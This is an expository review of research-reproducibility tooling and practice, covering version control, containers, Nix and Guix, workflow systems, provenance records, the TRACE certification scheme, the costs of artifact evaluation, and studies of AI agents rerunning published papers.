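The auditor needs to know which output file held the score and what the authors did to it before putting it in the paper's table, a step that is easy to overlook. Kraßnitzer (2024), in *AutoAppendix*, tried to run 18 artifacts from the supercomputing conference SC24. One, a simulator, installed and ran without trouble, but its appendix did not identify which settings file belonged to which plot, or make clear that readers had to multiply some results by four or eight to match the paper.

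The table also depends on the evaluation script, the trained model and the test patients. Earlier steps used the training script, its settings and random seed, and the cleaned patient records, which a cleaning script produced from raw records. The auditor needs the exact version of each, the order in which the authors ran the steps, and a description of the software and the machine. The auditor also needs to know about the runs the authors discarded, which the table doesn't show.

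Authors often can't supply all this from memory. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists details that artifact descriptions commonly omit, including hardware, software versions, the exact state of the code, and environment variables (settings that a program reads from the operating system). Researchers may never have known some of these details, especially if somebody else set up the machine. Software that records them automatically is therefore more dependable than a README written months later.

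| What the auditor needs | What can supply it | A common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Git commit, code archive | The authors ran changes they never committed |
| Input data | Data archive, hash of each file | The data are confidential or keep changing |
| Settings and seed | Settings file, experiment tracker | Someone typed a value by hand |
| Software environment | Container, Nix or Guix | The recipe now produces different software |
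| Machine | Experiment tracker, written description | Nobody else has the same machine |
| Order of steps | Workflow system | One step happened in a spreadsheet |
| Discarded runs | Experiment tracker | Some runs took place outside the tracker |

### Fixing the code and the data

Most researchers keep their code in Git, a version-control program that saves successive states of a folder. Each saved state is called a commit, and Git identifies it by a hash. A repository link that doesn't specify a commit leads to the latest state, which may not be the one that produced the paper's results.

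In *Longevity of Artifacts in Leading Parallel and Distributed Systems Conferences*, Guilloteau, Ciorba and colleagues (2024) examined 296 papers from five 2023 conferences. For 93% of the artifacts shared only through Git, the authors didn't specify a commit. Many repositories were also a single "dump" of finished files with almost no history. An auditor can run such code but can't tell whether the authors changed it after seeing their results.

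A repository can also disappear, so Guilloteau and colleagues recommend depositing data in Zenodo and code in Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. Software Heritage calculates each file's identifier from its content, so a reader can recalculate it to confirm that the file is the right one.

A hash does the same for data, even when the authors can't publish the file. If the hospital gives the auditor a copy of the patient records, the auditor can check that copy against the hash the authors recorded. This doesn't work if the authors queried a live database and kept no copy, because the same query will return different patients a year later.

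### Containers

Docker, a widely used container tool, builds an *image*, a snapshot of the files a program needs, including its libraries. It follows a *Dockerfile*, a short list of instructions such as "start from this version of Python, then install these packages". Courtès (2026), who develops the rival tool Guix, points out in *Paper on reproducible Docker images* that the step from Dockerfile to image is not reproducible. People nonetheless often treat the two as interchangeable.

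If the authors archived the container image, an auditor with compatible hardware can start the same software years later. This works well in the short term, and Kraßnitzer found that most of the containerised SC24 artifacts ran without further effort. If the authors kept only the Dockerfile, the auditor must rebuild the image, and any install instruction that doesn't specify a package version will fetch whatever version is current.

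In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023, less than two years earlier. About 72% still produced an image. They could compare the packages in 1,096 of these images with the originals. Only 70 had the same version of every package, or 271 if the smallest updates are ignored. In half of the 1,096, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed.

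Malka and colleagues found addresses for 3,620 of the original images but could download only 1,541, because owners routinely delete old images from the public registries. A link to a registry is therefore a poor substitute for depositing the image in an archive.

Most of those images came from ordinary software projects, and researchers might take more care. Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba (2025) began testing this directly in *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts*, rebuilding five artifacts from the computing conference Euro-Par every month. In the three artifacts they report separately, between 12% and 28% of the packages changed over ten months. Across all five, more than half of the 29 packages installed with Python's own installer changed within three months. The sample is small, but some of the changes came in the first month, so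 two evaluators on the same committee could build the same Dockerfile a few weeks apart and test different software.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) used a much stricter test, rebuilding images twice in succession and checking whether the two copies were bit-for-bit identical.

Of 2,000 GitHub repositories, 1,123 produced a Docker image, and only 30 of those produced a bitwise identical image when built again. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical. Many of the remaining differences were in system logs and caches, which would seldom alter a research result. Bitwise identity matters more to someone who wants proof that an image came from a particular Dockerfile and that nobody added anything else.

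The usual advice is to write an exact version number for everything the Dockerfile installs. Malka and colleagues found that following this and similar recommendations explained only 5% to 27% of the variation between images, depending on the measure. One likely reason is that each named package brings in others that the Dockerfile doesn't mention.

Even a perfectly preserved image doesn't show which packages affect the result or why the authors chose those versions, and one of the Euro-Par environments contained 423 packages. An image may also contain a compiled program without its source code. The Dockerfile is easier to read but may no longer build the same image, so an auditor needs the image, the Dockerfile and the source code.

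### Nix and Guix

Nix and Guix are *functional package managers*, which treat building a package like a mathematical function, where the same inputs should always give the same output. They build each package in a closed environment containing only its declared inputs and store it under a name that includes a hash of those inputs. An author who records one commit of the Nix package collection fixes the versions of Python, every library Python uses, and everything those depend on.

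In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann tried to rebuild tens of thousands of packages from each of 29 versions of the Nix collection, dating from 2015 to 2024, and succeeded with nearly all of them. In an earlier test quoted in a mailing-list discussion, *Rebuildling software years later*, 99.94% of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old version still built.

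That looks far better than Docker's 72%, but the samples differ. Volunteers maintain the Nix collection and keep its packages working together, while the Docker builds came from arbitrary GitHub projects. The comparison probably exaggerates what a researcher would gain by switching to Nix, though a real gain is likely because Nix pins its inputs.

Neither tool preserves the machine, so Guilloteau and colleagues recommend shared research facilities such as Chameleon, where an auditor can at least apply to use the same type of computer. They also propose a longevity badge that would require an average score of 3, with an artifact's availability, software environment and experimental platform each scored from 0 to 4. Two of the 168 artifacts in their 2023 survey might have earned it.

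### The order of the steps

An auditor with the right files and software may still run the scripts in the wrong order. A workflow system prevents this. In Snakemake, the author writes a rule for each step that names its input files, its output files and the command that makes the outputs from the inputs. When someone requests the results table, Snakemake works backwards through the rules to find the steps that produce it, then runs them in order. Nextflow instead links steps through the data that pass between them. The Common Workflow Language (CWL) is a shared format for describing workflows that several different systems can run.

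*Applying the FAIR Principles to computational workflows* (2024) lists reproducibility and provenance among the benefits of workflow systems. Some of this follows from how they work, since a step the author forgot to declare will usually stop the workflow on a new computer. But few computer scientists seem to use them for their own experiments. Guilloteau and colleagues saw none in the 2023 artifacts, where authors relied on long scripts or on commands for the evaluator to copy from a README.

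It is less clear whether workflow systems raise success rates. In 2012, *Why workflows break* examined published workflows for Taverna, an older system, and found that as many as 80% failed to run or to give the same results. They failed largely because they depended on outside resources, often online services, that had changed or disappeared. Running the steps in the right order could not prevent this.

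Snakemake and Nextflow workflows more often package their software in containers. In *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries*, Grayson, Marinov and colleagues (2023) tried to rerun workflows from two public collections automatically and concluded that community standards made a large difference. Workflows in nf-core, a Nextflow collection, usually include a test configuration that gives a program the settings it needs to start them.

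Grayson and colleagues counted a run as successful if it finished without crashing, so their study gives only an upper limit on reproducibility. A stricter test would have been difficult because the most common kind of output was plain text with no fixed structure, which a program can't reliably compare. The study also had no comparison group of similar analyses without a workflow system, so it doesn't show how much the workflow system contributed to reproducibility.

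### Recording a run as it happens

Other tools require less planning. ReproZip monitors a program's requests to the operating system, including each request to open a file. It then packs those files with the libraries and environment details into a portable archive, according to the University of Chicago's *Reproducibility Resources*. The archive would include the kind of forgotten data file that stopped so many of the reruns described earlier. noWorkflow records what happens inside a Python script without requiring the author to define a workflow, and Sciunit keeps a history of runs that users can compare.

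These tools record only the runs that the author starts under them. ReproZip shows which files the program opened but, like a container, doesn't show why the program needed them.

MLflow and Weights & Biases are experiment trackers, which are databases for training runs. The researcher adds a few lines to the training script, and the tracker stores the settings, the scores as training proceeds, and often the Git commit and the type of processor. Researchers use trackers mainly to compare their own experiments, so the records often include what a replication package leaves out, such as crashed runs and settings that worked worse. If an auditor suspects selective reporting, a full export from the tracker may be more useful than the final code.

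### Joining the records together

The auditor may now have a commit, a container, a workflow and a tracker's database, with nothing to connect them to the cell. PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common way to describe the connections. It has three basic elements: *entities* (things such as files or numbers), *activities* (things that happen, such as a training run) and *agents* (the people, organisations or programs responsible). This record for the 84% uses a simplified PROV notation and invented values:

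```
entity(cell,           value="84%", place="main table")
entity(model,          hash="c81a...")
entity(train_patients, hash="9f2c...")
entity(test_patients,  hash="77e0...")
entity(code,           commit="4b7e1d0")
entity(settings,       days=30, seed=17)
entity(image,          hash="e35b...")

activity(train,    start="4 March 09:10", end="4 March 11:42")
activity(evaluate, start="4 March 11:45", end="4 March 11:47")

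used(train, train_patients)
used(train, code)
used(train, settings)
used(train, image)
wasGeneratedBy(model, train)

used(evaluate, model)
used(evaluate, test_patients)
used(evaluate, code)
used(evaluate, image)
wasGeneratedBy(cell, evaluate)

wasAssociatedWith(train, first_author)
wasAssociatedWith(evaluate, first_author)
```

The auditor starts with the line recording that *evaluate* generated the cell, finds what *evaluate* used, and traces the model back to the training run. A program can do the same for every cell in the paper and list those without a complete path.

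This record begins with two files of patients and doesn't show how the team made them. If it also covered the earlier steps, the auditor could see whether the team filled in missing values before separating the test patients, the mistake that caused the leakage in the civil-war papers. But if a single script did both steps, the record would show only raw data going in and two files coming out, and the auditor would have to read the script to find out the order.

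A PROV record also needs to accompany the files it describes. RO-Crate, a format for doing this, is a folder of research files with one extra file, readable by both people and programs, that lists the contents and how they relate. Three additional profiles describe software runs in increasing detail. Process Run Crate describes programs run without a workflow system, Workflow Run Crate describes a workflow's overall inputs and outputs, and Provenance Run Crate adds each step in between. An auditor looking for leakage would want a Provenance Run Crate.

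### Why the author's own log is not independent evidence

An author could write the whole record above in a text editor, and the hashes would not prevent this. They show that the auditor's copy of a file is the one named in the record, but not that the program ever read it. If the run on 4 March printed 81%, the author could record a different result and the input files' hashes would still match.

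An honest author's record can be wrong too. Keahey and colleagues mention repositories that are incomplete because researchers modified their local copies. The record would then list commit 4b7e1d0, even though the code that ran also included uncommitted changes.

Such a log is still useful for finding mistakes. An auditor can check whether the model file is older than the code that supposedly created it, or whether 20 runs fit into the stated hours. But someone who expects these checks can make the times agree. Independent evidence requires a record that someone other than the author made while the computation was running. The signed attestations in the previous section are one way to get such a record from the author's own computer.

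### TRACE

TRACE, short for "Transparency Certified", is meant for computations that outsiders can't repeat. The data may be confidential or arrive as a stream that nobody stores, or the program may need a very large machine that only authorised users can use. TRACE certifies the original run instead of requiring a second one.

The witness is whoever operates the computer system, such as a university computing centre or a government agency. TRACE asks these operators to adopt certain practices so that readers don't have to rely on researchers certifying themselves. Suppose the authors of the hypothetical minimum-wage study analyse payroll records on a state agency's server:

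1. The agency publishes a description of its system. TRACE requires this to include what the system records and the public key that readers will use to check its signatures.
2. Before and after each processing step, the system lists the files present and calculates a checksum, a kind of hash, for each. It also describes the step itself, and TRACE allows for manual steps as well as programs.
3. The system packages these records with the code and any results it can release. It signs the package, and an independent timestamp authority signs it too, which fixes the date.

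The signed package is a *Transparent Research Object*. *TROV* explains that it identifies the files and computations behind a result, the system that supervised them, and the conditions it enforced. One possible condition is that the program had no internet access, which would rule out data from outside the record. A reader can check the signatures and see that the published table came from a particular script and a payroll file with a particular checksum, without seeing anyone's pay.

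When someone with access runs confidential code for the American Economic Association, readers could check a signed record of the run. The TRACE project also proposes that authors in general run their packages through the SIVACOR service before submission, so that even a journal without a data editor could rely on the result.

TRACE works only if readers trust the operator. In the Research Data Alliance's *P22 Asynchronous Discussion*, the TRACE team argues that people may trust a university or a government research centre more than an individual researcher, though not completely. The Duke case is a reason for caution. A computing centre usually has less at stake in a particular finding than the researchers who announced it, but it belongs to the same institution as they do.

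Like K-Veritas, TRACE can't detect analyses the authors tried elsewhere or changes they made to the data before uploading it. The agency can prevent such changes by supplying the payroll file itself.

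## What do the checks cost, and who takes part?

The checks described so far all take time, much of it from students and early-career researchers. The best record of the hours they spend is a survey of evaluators at SC21, the 2021 edition of a large supercomputing conference, reported in *Expanding the Scope of Artifact Evaluation at HPC Conferences* (Malik, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2022). The 14 evaluators who responded spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact, and some spent as many as 30.

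SC21 assigned about two evaluators to each of 69 artifacts. Each evaluator spent about 13 hours per artifact, so checking one paper took about 25 hours. Checking all 69 took about 1,700 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work for one person. The evaluators who reported their hours may have been unusually committed, but 13 hours is plausible because the organisers had expected 20.

D'Elia and colleagues do not report how long reviews took at EuroSys. Its committee averaged 64 members and grew to 98 in 2025, when 45 artifacts received about three reviews each, or about 135 in total. If each review took as long as at SC21, reviewers needed about 40 hours in total for each paper. This estimate is rough because supercomputing artifacts may be harder to run than those at EuroSys.

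The American Economic Association pays the wages of the people who check its replication packages, and Cornell contributes tuition waivers and all the computing time. According to the AEA Data Editor, the lab that does the checks has employed 201 undergraduates, seven graduate students and three pre-docs (research assistants who have not yet started a doctorate). The data editor doesn't give a dollar budget or the hours spent per package, but expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years.

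*Reproducibility Certification*, from the French secure-data centre CASD, lists prices for checking papers that use CASD's confidential records. Cascad charges €500 to check a paper. The checker also needs a secure machine from CASD, and this is free for a project's first certification but costs €2,000 for each later one. Each later certification therefore costs €2,500 in total, mostly for secure access to the data.

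The Institute for Replication's reanalyses take much longer. The supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* gives an average of 13 active days per team, but this is probably too low. The supplement also reports that about half the teams took 5 to 20 days, most of the others 25 to 85, and about 8% more than 100. Even if every team had worked the fewest days in its range, the average would be about 20. Neither figure is easy to convert into hours, because teams had up to seven members and some may have worked only briefly on each day they counted.

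| Check | Who does the work | Working time per paper | Elapsed time | Computing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSys 2025 | About three volunteers | About 40 hours (estimated from SC21) | About 20 days | Evaluators' machines, research clouds or authors' machines | Volunteers give their time |
| SC21 | About two volunteers | About 25 hours | 3 to 4 weeks | Largely shared research machines | Volunteers give their time |
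| AEA lab | Paid undergraduates and their supervisors | Not stated | Not stated; usually one or two rounds | Cornell provides it | The AEA, with help from Cornell |
| cascad, with CASD data | One accredited staff member | Not stated | 15 to 30 days | Free for a project's first certificate, then €2,000 | The researcher, except for the first secure machine |
| Institute for Replication | One to seven researchers | 13 or more active days per team | Within a year for 85% of early teams | Not stated | Participants give their time |

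None of these figures includes the time authors spend preparing their files. SC21 gave authors three weeks after acceptance to prepare their artifacts, and EuroSys gave them 13 days in 2025, but these deadlines don't measure how much work authors did. Authors also have to answer questions during the check. At SC21, evaluators and authors exchanged 879 comments through the review site, about 13 per artifact, and more by email and Slack.

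### Costs paid once and costs paid for every paper

The cost per paper falls when a team checks more papers, because some of its costs are fixed. In *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, Pérignon separates the fixed cost of software and other computing infrastructure from the variable costs of labour, computing and access to data. He reports a calculation based on the number of papers that 12 leading economics journals publish. A check would cost an average of $763 if each journal had its own team, and $330 if all 12 shared one.

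These are modelled costs, and Pérignon co-founded cascad, which would benefit if journals hired a shared checker. But his reasoning is sound, especially for confidential data. He cites a count of 134 articles that used CASD's data and appeared in 91 journals. If each journal checked its own articles, it would have to go through a long accreditation process, often for a single paper. Cascad already has accredited staff who can do the checks for every journal.

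The American Economic Association already gets part of this saving, because one lab serves all its journals. At the modelled rates, checking about 400 articles a year would cost between $130,000 and $305,000, though the lab's real costs could differ a great deal.

The time spent on training depends on how long people stay. The AEA's lab trains a new group of undergraduates every four months, giving each student 20 hours of training. Averaged over the 2,791 manuscripts the lab has received, this comes to less than an hour and a half per manuscript. EuroSys retains less experience, since only 11 members of its 2024 committee returned in 2025 and its chairs usually serve for a single edition. D'Elia and colleagues write that new chairs get general advice from their predecessors but no written record of how earlier chairs handled difficult cases. USENIX Security appoints chairs for overlapping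 two-year terms, which preserves more knowledge but makes it harder to find people willing to serve.

Labour is harder to share between papers. According to Pérignon, cascad's slowest task, apart from getting access to restricted data, is rebuilding the authors' computing environment. Its checkers also have to search long output files for the published numbers, because many authors' scripts don't produce the tables and figures automatically. Authors could remove much of this work by supplying a container and a script that writes each table to its own file.

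Journals would also save labour if authors used SIVACOR before submission. The TRACE project estimates that 20% to 40% of the AEA's submissions would suit it. The lab would probably save a smaller share of its time, because the papers that suit an automated check are likely to be ones its students can already rerun quickly.

### Who does the checking

The Institute for Replication recruits many of its teams through "Replication Games", events where researchers begin work on a paper together. Most of the participants it asked said they came to learn about replication, meet other researchers or contribute to open science. More than 90% of those who registered took part, and 85% of the teams from the first two events finished a report within a year.

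However, volunteers may avoid the papers that take longest to reproduce. About a quarter of the Institute's teams said the time needed to reproduce the results influenced their choice of paper, and 19% mentioned the size of the replication package. The Institute had advised them to consider such factors. This is sensible for an event, but it makes papers with long computations less likely to be checked.

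Conferences can assign artifacts to evaluators, but they still depend on goodwill. EuroSys had so many volunteers in 2025 that half its committee worked on the spring papers and half on the autumn ones. At SC21, 71% of the evaluators who answered a survey wanted no more than two artifacts each, and the others no more than three. SC21 had 48 evaluators for 133 assignments, and a limit of two each would have required 67.

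### How many authors take part

| Venue | What authors had to do | How many took part |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2010–2020 | Encouraged to share code or data | 67 of 1,347 papers (5%) |
| *Journal of Development Economics*, four volumes from 2022 | Required to share, with little enforcement | 14 of 62 papers (23%), leaving out 13 that reported confidential data |
| EuroSys, 2021–2025 | Invited to submit an artifact | 58% of accepted papers, on average |
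| SC21 | Invited to apply for badges | 69 of 99 papers (70%) |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, but not required, to share code | 74% of accepted papers |
| American Economic Association | Required to satisfy the data editor before final acceptance | All papers with computations |

Optional schemes have done much better in computer science than at the finance journal. Many computing papers present a new program that the authors want others to use, so sharing it helps them. An economist's code is usually useful only for one paper, and the data may be the most valuable thing the author has.

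The first two rows come from different studies. Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon (2021), in *The Economics of Research Reproducibility*, counted a finance paper as open if the journal's website had either its code or its data. The Institute for Replication looked for a full package at the development journal. It found none for 47 papers and wrote to their authors, but only seven sent one. Some of the others didn't know about the rule, and a few said they had already given their files to the journal and were surprised that it had not posted them.

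Some journals have clearly enforced their rules better, since Chang and Li found files for most of the papers covered by one.

Review at the SC conference led authors to improve their artifact descriptions. The conference began asking for these descriptions in 2015, when only one paper had one. By 2017, 39 papers had them, and in 2019 the conference made them compulsory. But many authors filled in the form badly. Malik and colleagues report that in 2021 reviewers first rated 101 of 297 descriptions inadequate. After discussions with authors, who updated 87 descriptions, only seven were still inadequate.

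Reviewing the descriptions took much less time than evaluating artifacts. Three-quarters of the evaluators surveyed spent between 5 and 16 hours on seven or eight descriptions, or at most about two hours on each, compared with the 13 hours they spent on an artifact. However, a good description doesn't show that the code works.

### Why authors decline

Colliard and colleagues describe the author's decision with a simple model. Leaving out some detail, an author's payoff from publishing in a journal is

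payoff = value of reaching the journal's readers − C(q, X) − submission fee

Here *q* is the level of reproducibility the journal demands, and *C* is the author's cost of reaching it, which depends on *X*, the features of the article, such as whether it uses a company's private data. Readers benefit from a higher *q*, but authors do most of the extra work. Two journals competing for the same authors can therefore each attract more of them by demanding less, and both end up with a lower standard than would be best for authors and readers together. A leading journal can demand more because authors badly want to reach its readers. Consistent with this, the *American Economic Review* acted before the other four of the five most prestigious economics journals.

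The largest burden on authors is probably the time it takes to clean the data, document the code and help other people use it. Sharing also makes it easier for others to find an embarrassing mistake or to use the data for a follow-up paper before the authors do. The *Journal of Financial Economics* later compromised by requiring authors to hand over their files but letting them keep the files hidden for up to two years after publication.

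Authors may get little in return for sharing their work. In a 2010 survey by Stodden, almost half the respondents said a lack of incentives was an important reason for not sharing code. Colliard and colleagues found at best weak evidence in the literature that sharing data brings more citations. Winter and colleagues found much the same for artifacts in software engineering.

At the finance journal, Colliard and colleagues found no sign that authors who were senior, highly cited or at prestigious institutions were less willing to share. This offers some reassurance to editors who worry that strict rules will drive away the best authors. But only 67 papers came with any shared material, so Colliard and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference. Authors who ignore an optional request might also react differently to a compulsory one.

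In computing, hardware is a more common obstacle. Evaluators at SC21 said they lacked adequate hardware 57% of the time. D'Elia and colleagues add that AI research has increased competition for graphics processors, and that many research groups can't afford to rent machines just for a committee to test their work. A group could let evaluators use its own machines, but some universities forbid outside access.

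Companies have other reasons to refuse. Their papers often describe systems that have run for years with real customers, and sharing the code or data could harm privacy or the business. D'Elia and colleagues would therefore let authors with industry partners opt out even if evaluation became compulsory. They also report a fear among systems researchers that readers will take badges as a sign of a good paper, which would discourage work that is hard to evaluate, such as designing new hardware.

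Similar differences appear within a single conference. At SC21, nine of ten papers on data analysis and visualisation applied for badges, but three of seven on performance measurement did. Malik and colleagues think this is because results in performance measurement are harder to reproduce.

### Is the burden worth it?

Much of the work can be wasted if the check comes too early. SC21 received 361 papers and accepted 99, so if reviewers had fully evaluated every submission, most of their effort would have gone to papers that the conference rejected. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that authors start preparing artifacts once a paper survives the first round of review, but admit that many of those papers will still be rejected and that their authors may resent the extra work.

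In a survey of SC attendees, only 15% said that concerns about reproducibility were exaggerated, and 35% had used the information in an artifact appendix. The researchers who ran the survey nevertheless argued against strict verification at submission.

Pérignon replies that much of the benefit comes before anyone runs the code. While preparing their files for cascad, authors often find typos and other mistakes, which they can correct privately. If somebody else finds a mistake after publication, other researchers have to work out whether it was honest. Preparation also makes authors write down steps they had kept in their heads, and an outside check can reassure co-authors who lack the skills to review each other's work.

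This is plausible, but it rests on the experience of someone who runs a certification service. The better evidence, from the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* and EuroSys, concerns corrections that authors made after a checker raised a problem. To measure the effect of preparation alone, researchers would have to compare authors' results before and after they assembled their packages.

If Pérignon is right, a journal could get part of the benefit by requiring a package from all authors and running only a random sample, provided that authors faced a real penalty for sending a bad package. The development journal's experience suggests that the requirement alone would not be enough.

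A few hundred dollars per check is little compared with the salaries behind most empirical papers, but a small journal might have to pay it for every paper it accepts, while the benefits go mainly to readers. Pérignon therefore proposes that authors pay for checks they request, and that journals and research funders share the cost of compulsory ones.

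## Can AI agents take over the rerunning of human papers?

Much of the work of rerunning a paper is routine, such as downloading the files, installing missing software, correcting folder paths and searching the output for the published numbers. AI agents, language models that can run commands and edit files, can now do most of this for a well-kept replication package. The evidence that they can judge whether the code is correct is much weaker.

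### 384 political-science papers

The largest test so far appears to be *Scaling Reproducibility*, by Yiqing Xu and Leo Yang Yang. They sampled eight papers a year from each of three leading political-science journals between 2010 and 2025, with 3,382 statistical models in total. In their system, the language model Claude coordinates a set of ordinary programs:

1. The system finds the link to the replication package in the article's PDF and downloads the files.
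2. It prepares the code, for example by replacing folder paths that exist only on the author's computer. It then runs all the code and records every regression coefficient (an estimate of how strongly one factor is related to the outcome).
3. A model that can read images copies every coefficient from the article's regression tables.
4. A program rounds the computed coefficients to the same number of decimals as the published ones and looks for exact matches. It can use each computed coefficient only once.
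5. If 80% or fewer of the published coefficients match, the system can try up to three rounds of fixes before it gives a verdict.

Claude decides which program to run next and how to respond to an error, but it does not calculate estimates. Xu and Yang chose which results to reproduce, examined the failures, and reviewed new kinds of fix before adding them to the system. They report that nobody intervened during the runs, but they had already put a lot of work into preparing the system. On a separate set of 92 papers that they used to develop it, the success rate rose from about 63% to 92.5% as they added rules. They warn that the system may do less well on unfamiliar papers.

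Of the 384 papers, 109 had no package and another 24 had restricted data. The system reproduced every coefficient in 237 of the remaining 251, or 94.4%. Xu and Yang weighted the sample to represent all quantitative empirical papers in the three journals, and estimate that 29.6% of those papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted their transparency policies and 79.8% afterwards. For papers with packages, the median run took less than ten minutes and the longest took about an hour.

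Xu and Yang attribute much of this rise to journals checking packages before publication. Compulsory archiving would explain their results at least as well, because accessible packages nearly always worked, even in the years before the checks. The *American Political Science Review*, which began checking only around 2021, also improved more (from 16.9% to 73.0%) than the *American Journal of Political Science*, which began in 2015 (from 47.0% to 84.4%). The second journal had less room to improve, though, and checks may have helped by ensuring that authors deposited their files.

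The 94.4% covers only the coefficients in regression tables. The system did not compare standard errors, so a paper could pass even if it misreported which results were significant. It also ignored figures and could not handle very long computations. The test was strict in other ways, since one missing file could prevent a paper from counting as fully reproducible. Xu and Yang demonstrate the system on a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia, where it matched 31 of 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four depended on survey data that the author could not share.

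### Deciding on badges

Conference badges are harder to automate because evaluators have to decide what counts as working. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first turned ACM's badge descriptions into a detailed scoring guide, with advice from 20 people experienced with artifacts. When two of the researchers tried a draft of the guide on 24 artifacts, they agreed on the badge for only 54% of them. After the team clarified the rules, agreement was much higher on the 60 artifacts in the main test.

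The agent ArtifactCopilot assesses an artifact's availability, documentation, installation, execution, support for the paper's claims and reuse, in that order. After each stage, a program checks that the agent has supplied the required evidence, and a language model checks that the logs support the agent's conclusions. Fixed rules turn the scores into a badge.

ArtifactCopilot chose the same badge level as Wu and colleagues for 70.6% of 60 artifacts, averaged over three runs. The comparison used the researchers' own judgments rather than those of conference committees, and they followed the same guide as the agent, which probably raised the figure. Human evaluators also disagree with one another. When Kraßnitzer re-evaluated 18 artifacts from SC24, his verdict differed from the official reviewers' on about six.

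The agent usually erred by being too strict. When it judged an artifact functional, it was right 98.6% of the time, but it recognised only 71% of the functional artifacts and 49% of the reusable ones. Sometimes it lowered the score after one documented way of running the code failed for technical reasons, while another agent, Codex, tried a different way and succeeded. The agents most often disagreed with the researchers about whether an output supported a claim and whether a demonstration counted as reuse.

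Each ArtifactCopilot run cost about 12.5 cents in model fees, and none broke down. But only 32 of the 60 artifacts received the same badge in all three runs. At this price, a conference could run the agent several times on each artifact and send those with inconsistent badges to a person.

Wu and colleagues also gave the agent's reports to eight researchers, who felt more confident with a report than without one. Their decisions agreed with the report in 15 of 16 reviews. The reports may have been right, or the researchers may have deferred to them.

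### Benchmarks and missing code

Researchers have also built benchmarks, which give different agents the same tasks. In 2024, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced CORE-Bench, in which agents try to recover results reported in published papers. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference. The blog article *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best agent tested on PaperBench scored 21.0%, compared with 41.4% for human experts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The article also describes a July 2026 study by Hans and Bilionis in which an agent matched 158 targets. Because this is a count rather than a success rate, it can't be compared with PaperBench's percentages.

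Agents can also try to reproduce a result without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers. The papers all came from the Institute for Replication's collection, and checkers had already reproduced each one perfectly with its original code, so a failure could not mean that the published numbers were irreproducible. Some failures came from the agents' mistakes, and others from papers that did not fully describe their analysis. The original packages averaged about 5,600 lines of code, so it isn't surprising that the articles left out some details.

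### Teams with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing people and AI, which the Institute for Replication ran in 2024. The experiment divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance and could not read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

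| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed a good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

An error was major if it could affect the article's claims. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, but the differences between groups in minor errors could have arisen by chance. AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms, and their main problem was finding so few errors.

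The 37% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window with a Python environment, although the studies they checked used Stata or R. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results with only small adjustments, so an agent that can run the original code should do much better.

The result for major errors is harder to dismiss. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many as human-only teams, even though they could read all the same material. One possible explanation is that people who ask a chatbot about code read less of it themselves. But the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, which does not fit that explanation well, though the difference was not statistically significant.

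Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues suggest that AI could still be useful where a journal cannot afford human checks. They put the American Economic Association's cost at about $750 per article, so an agent could save money even if people had to handle every package it failed to reproduce, provided its reports of success could be trusted. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) proposes a fully AI-led system of this kind to flag possible problems.

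### Can a model tell whether code is right?

An agent could probably rerun the hypothetical hospital study in minutes and confirm the 84%. To find the miscounted patients, it would have to check whether the code does what the researchers intended.

Zhaohe Dong tested this kind of judgement in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. A language model wrote short programs for steps in scientific problems. Tests written by scientists showed that 81 of these programs were defective and 150 were correct. An auditor model from a different company then read each program eight times without seeing the tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if, in any reading, the auditor found a fault serious enough to reject it.

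| What the auditor received | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem as the task, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| One step as the task, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| One step as the task, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |

The programs were identical in all three rows. When the task description began with the whole problem, the auditor sometimes flagged a correct program for one step because it did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also flagged fewer of the defective programs.

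False alarms matter because most code that an auditor reads may be correct. Suppose that 25 of 100 programs are defective. At the rates in the second row, the auditor would flag about 18 defective programs and 27 correct ones. With one reading, it would flag about 15 of each. A person would have to sort through these flags, as authors have to with flags from statcheck.

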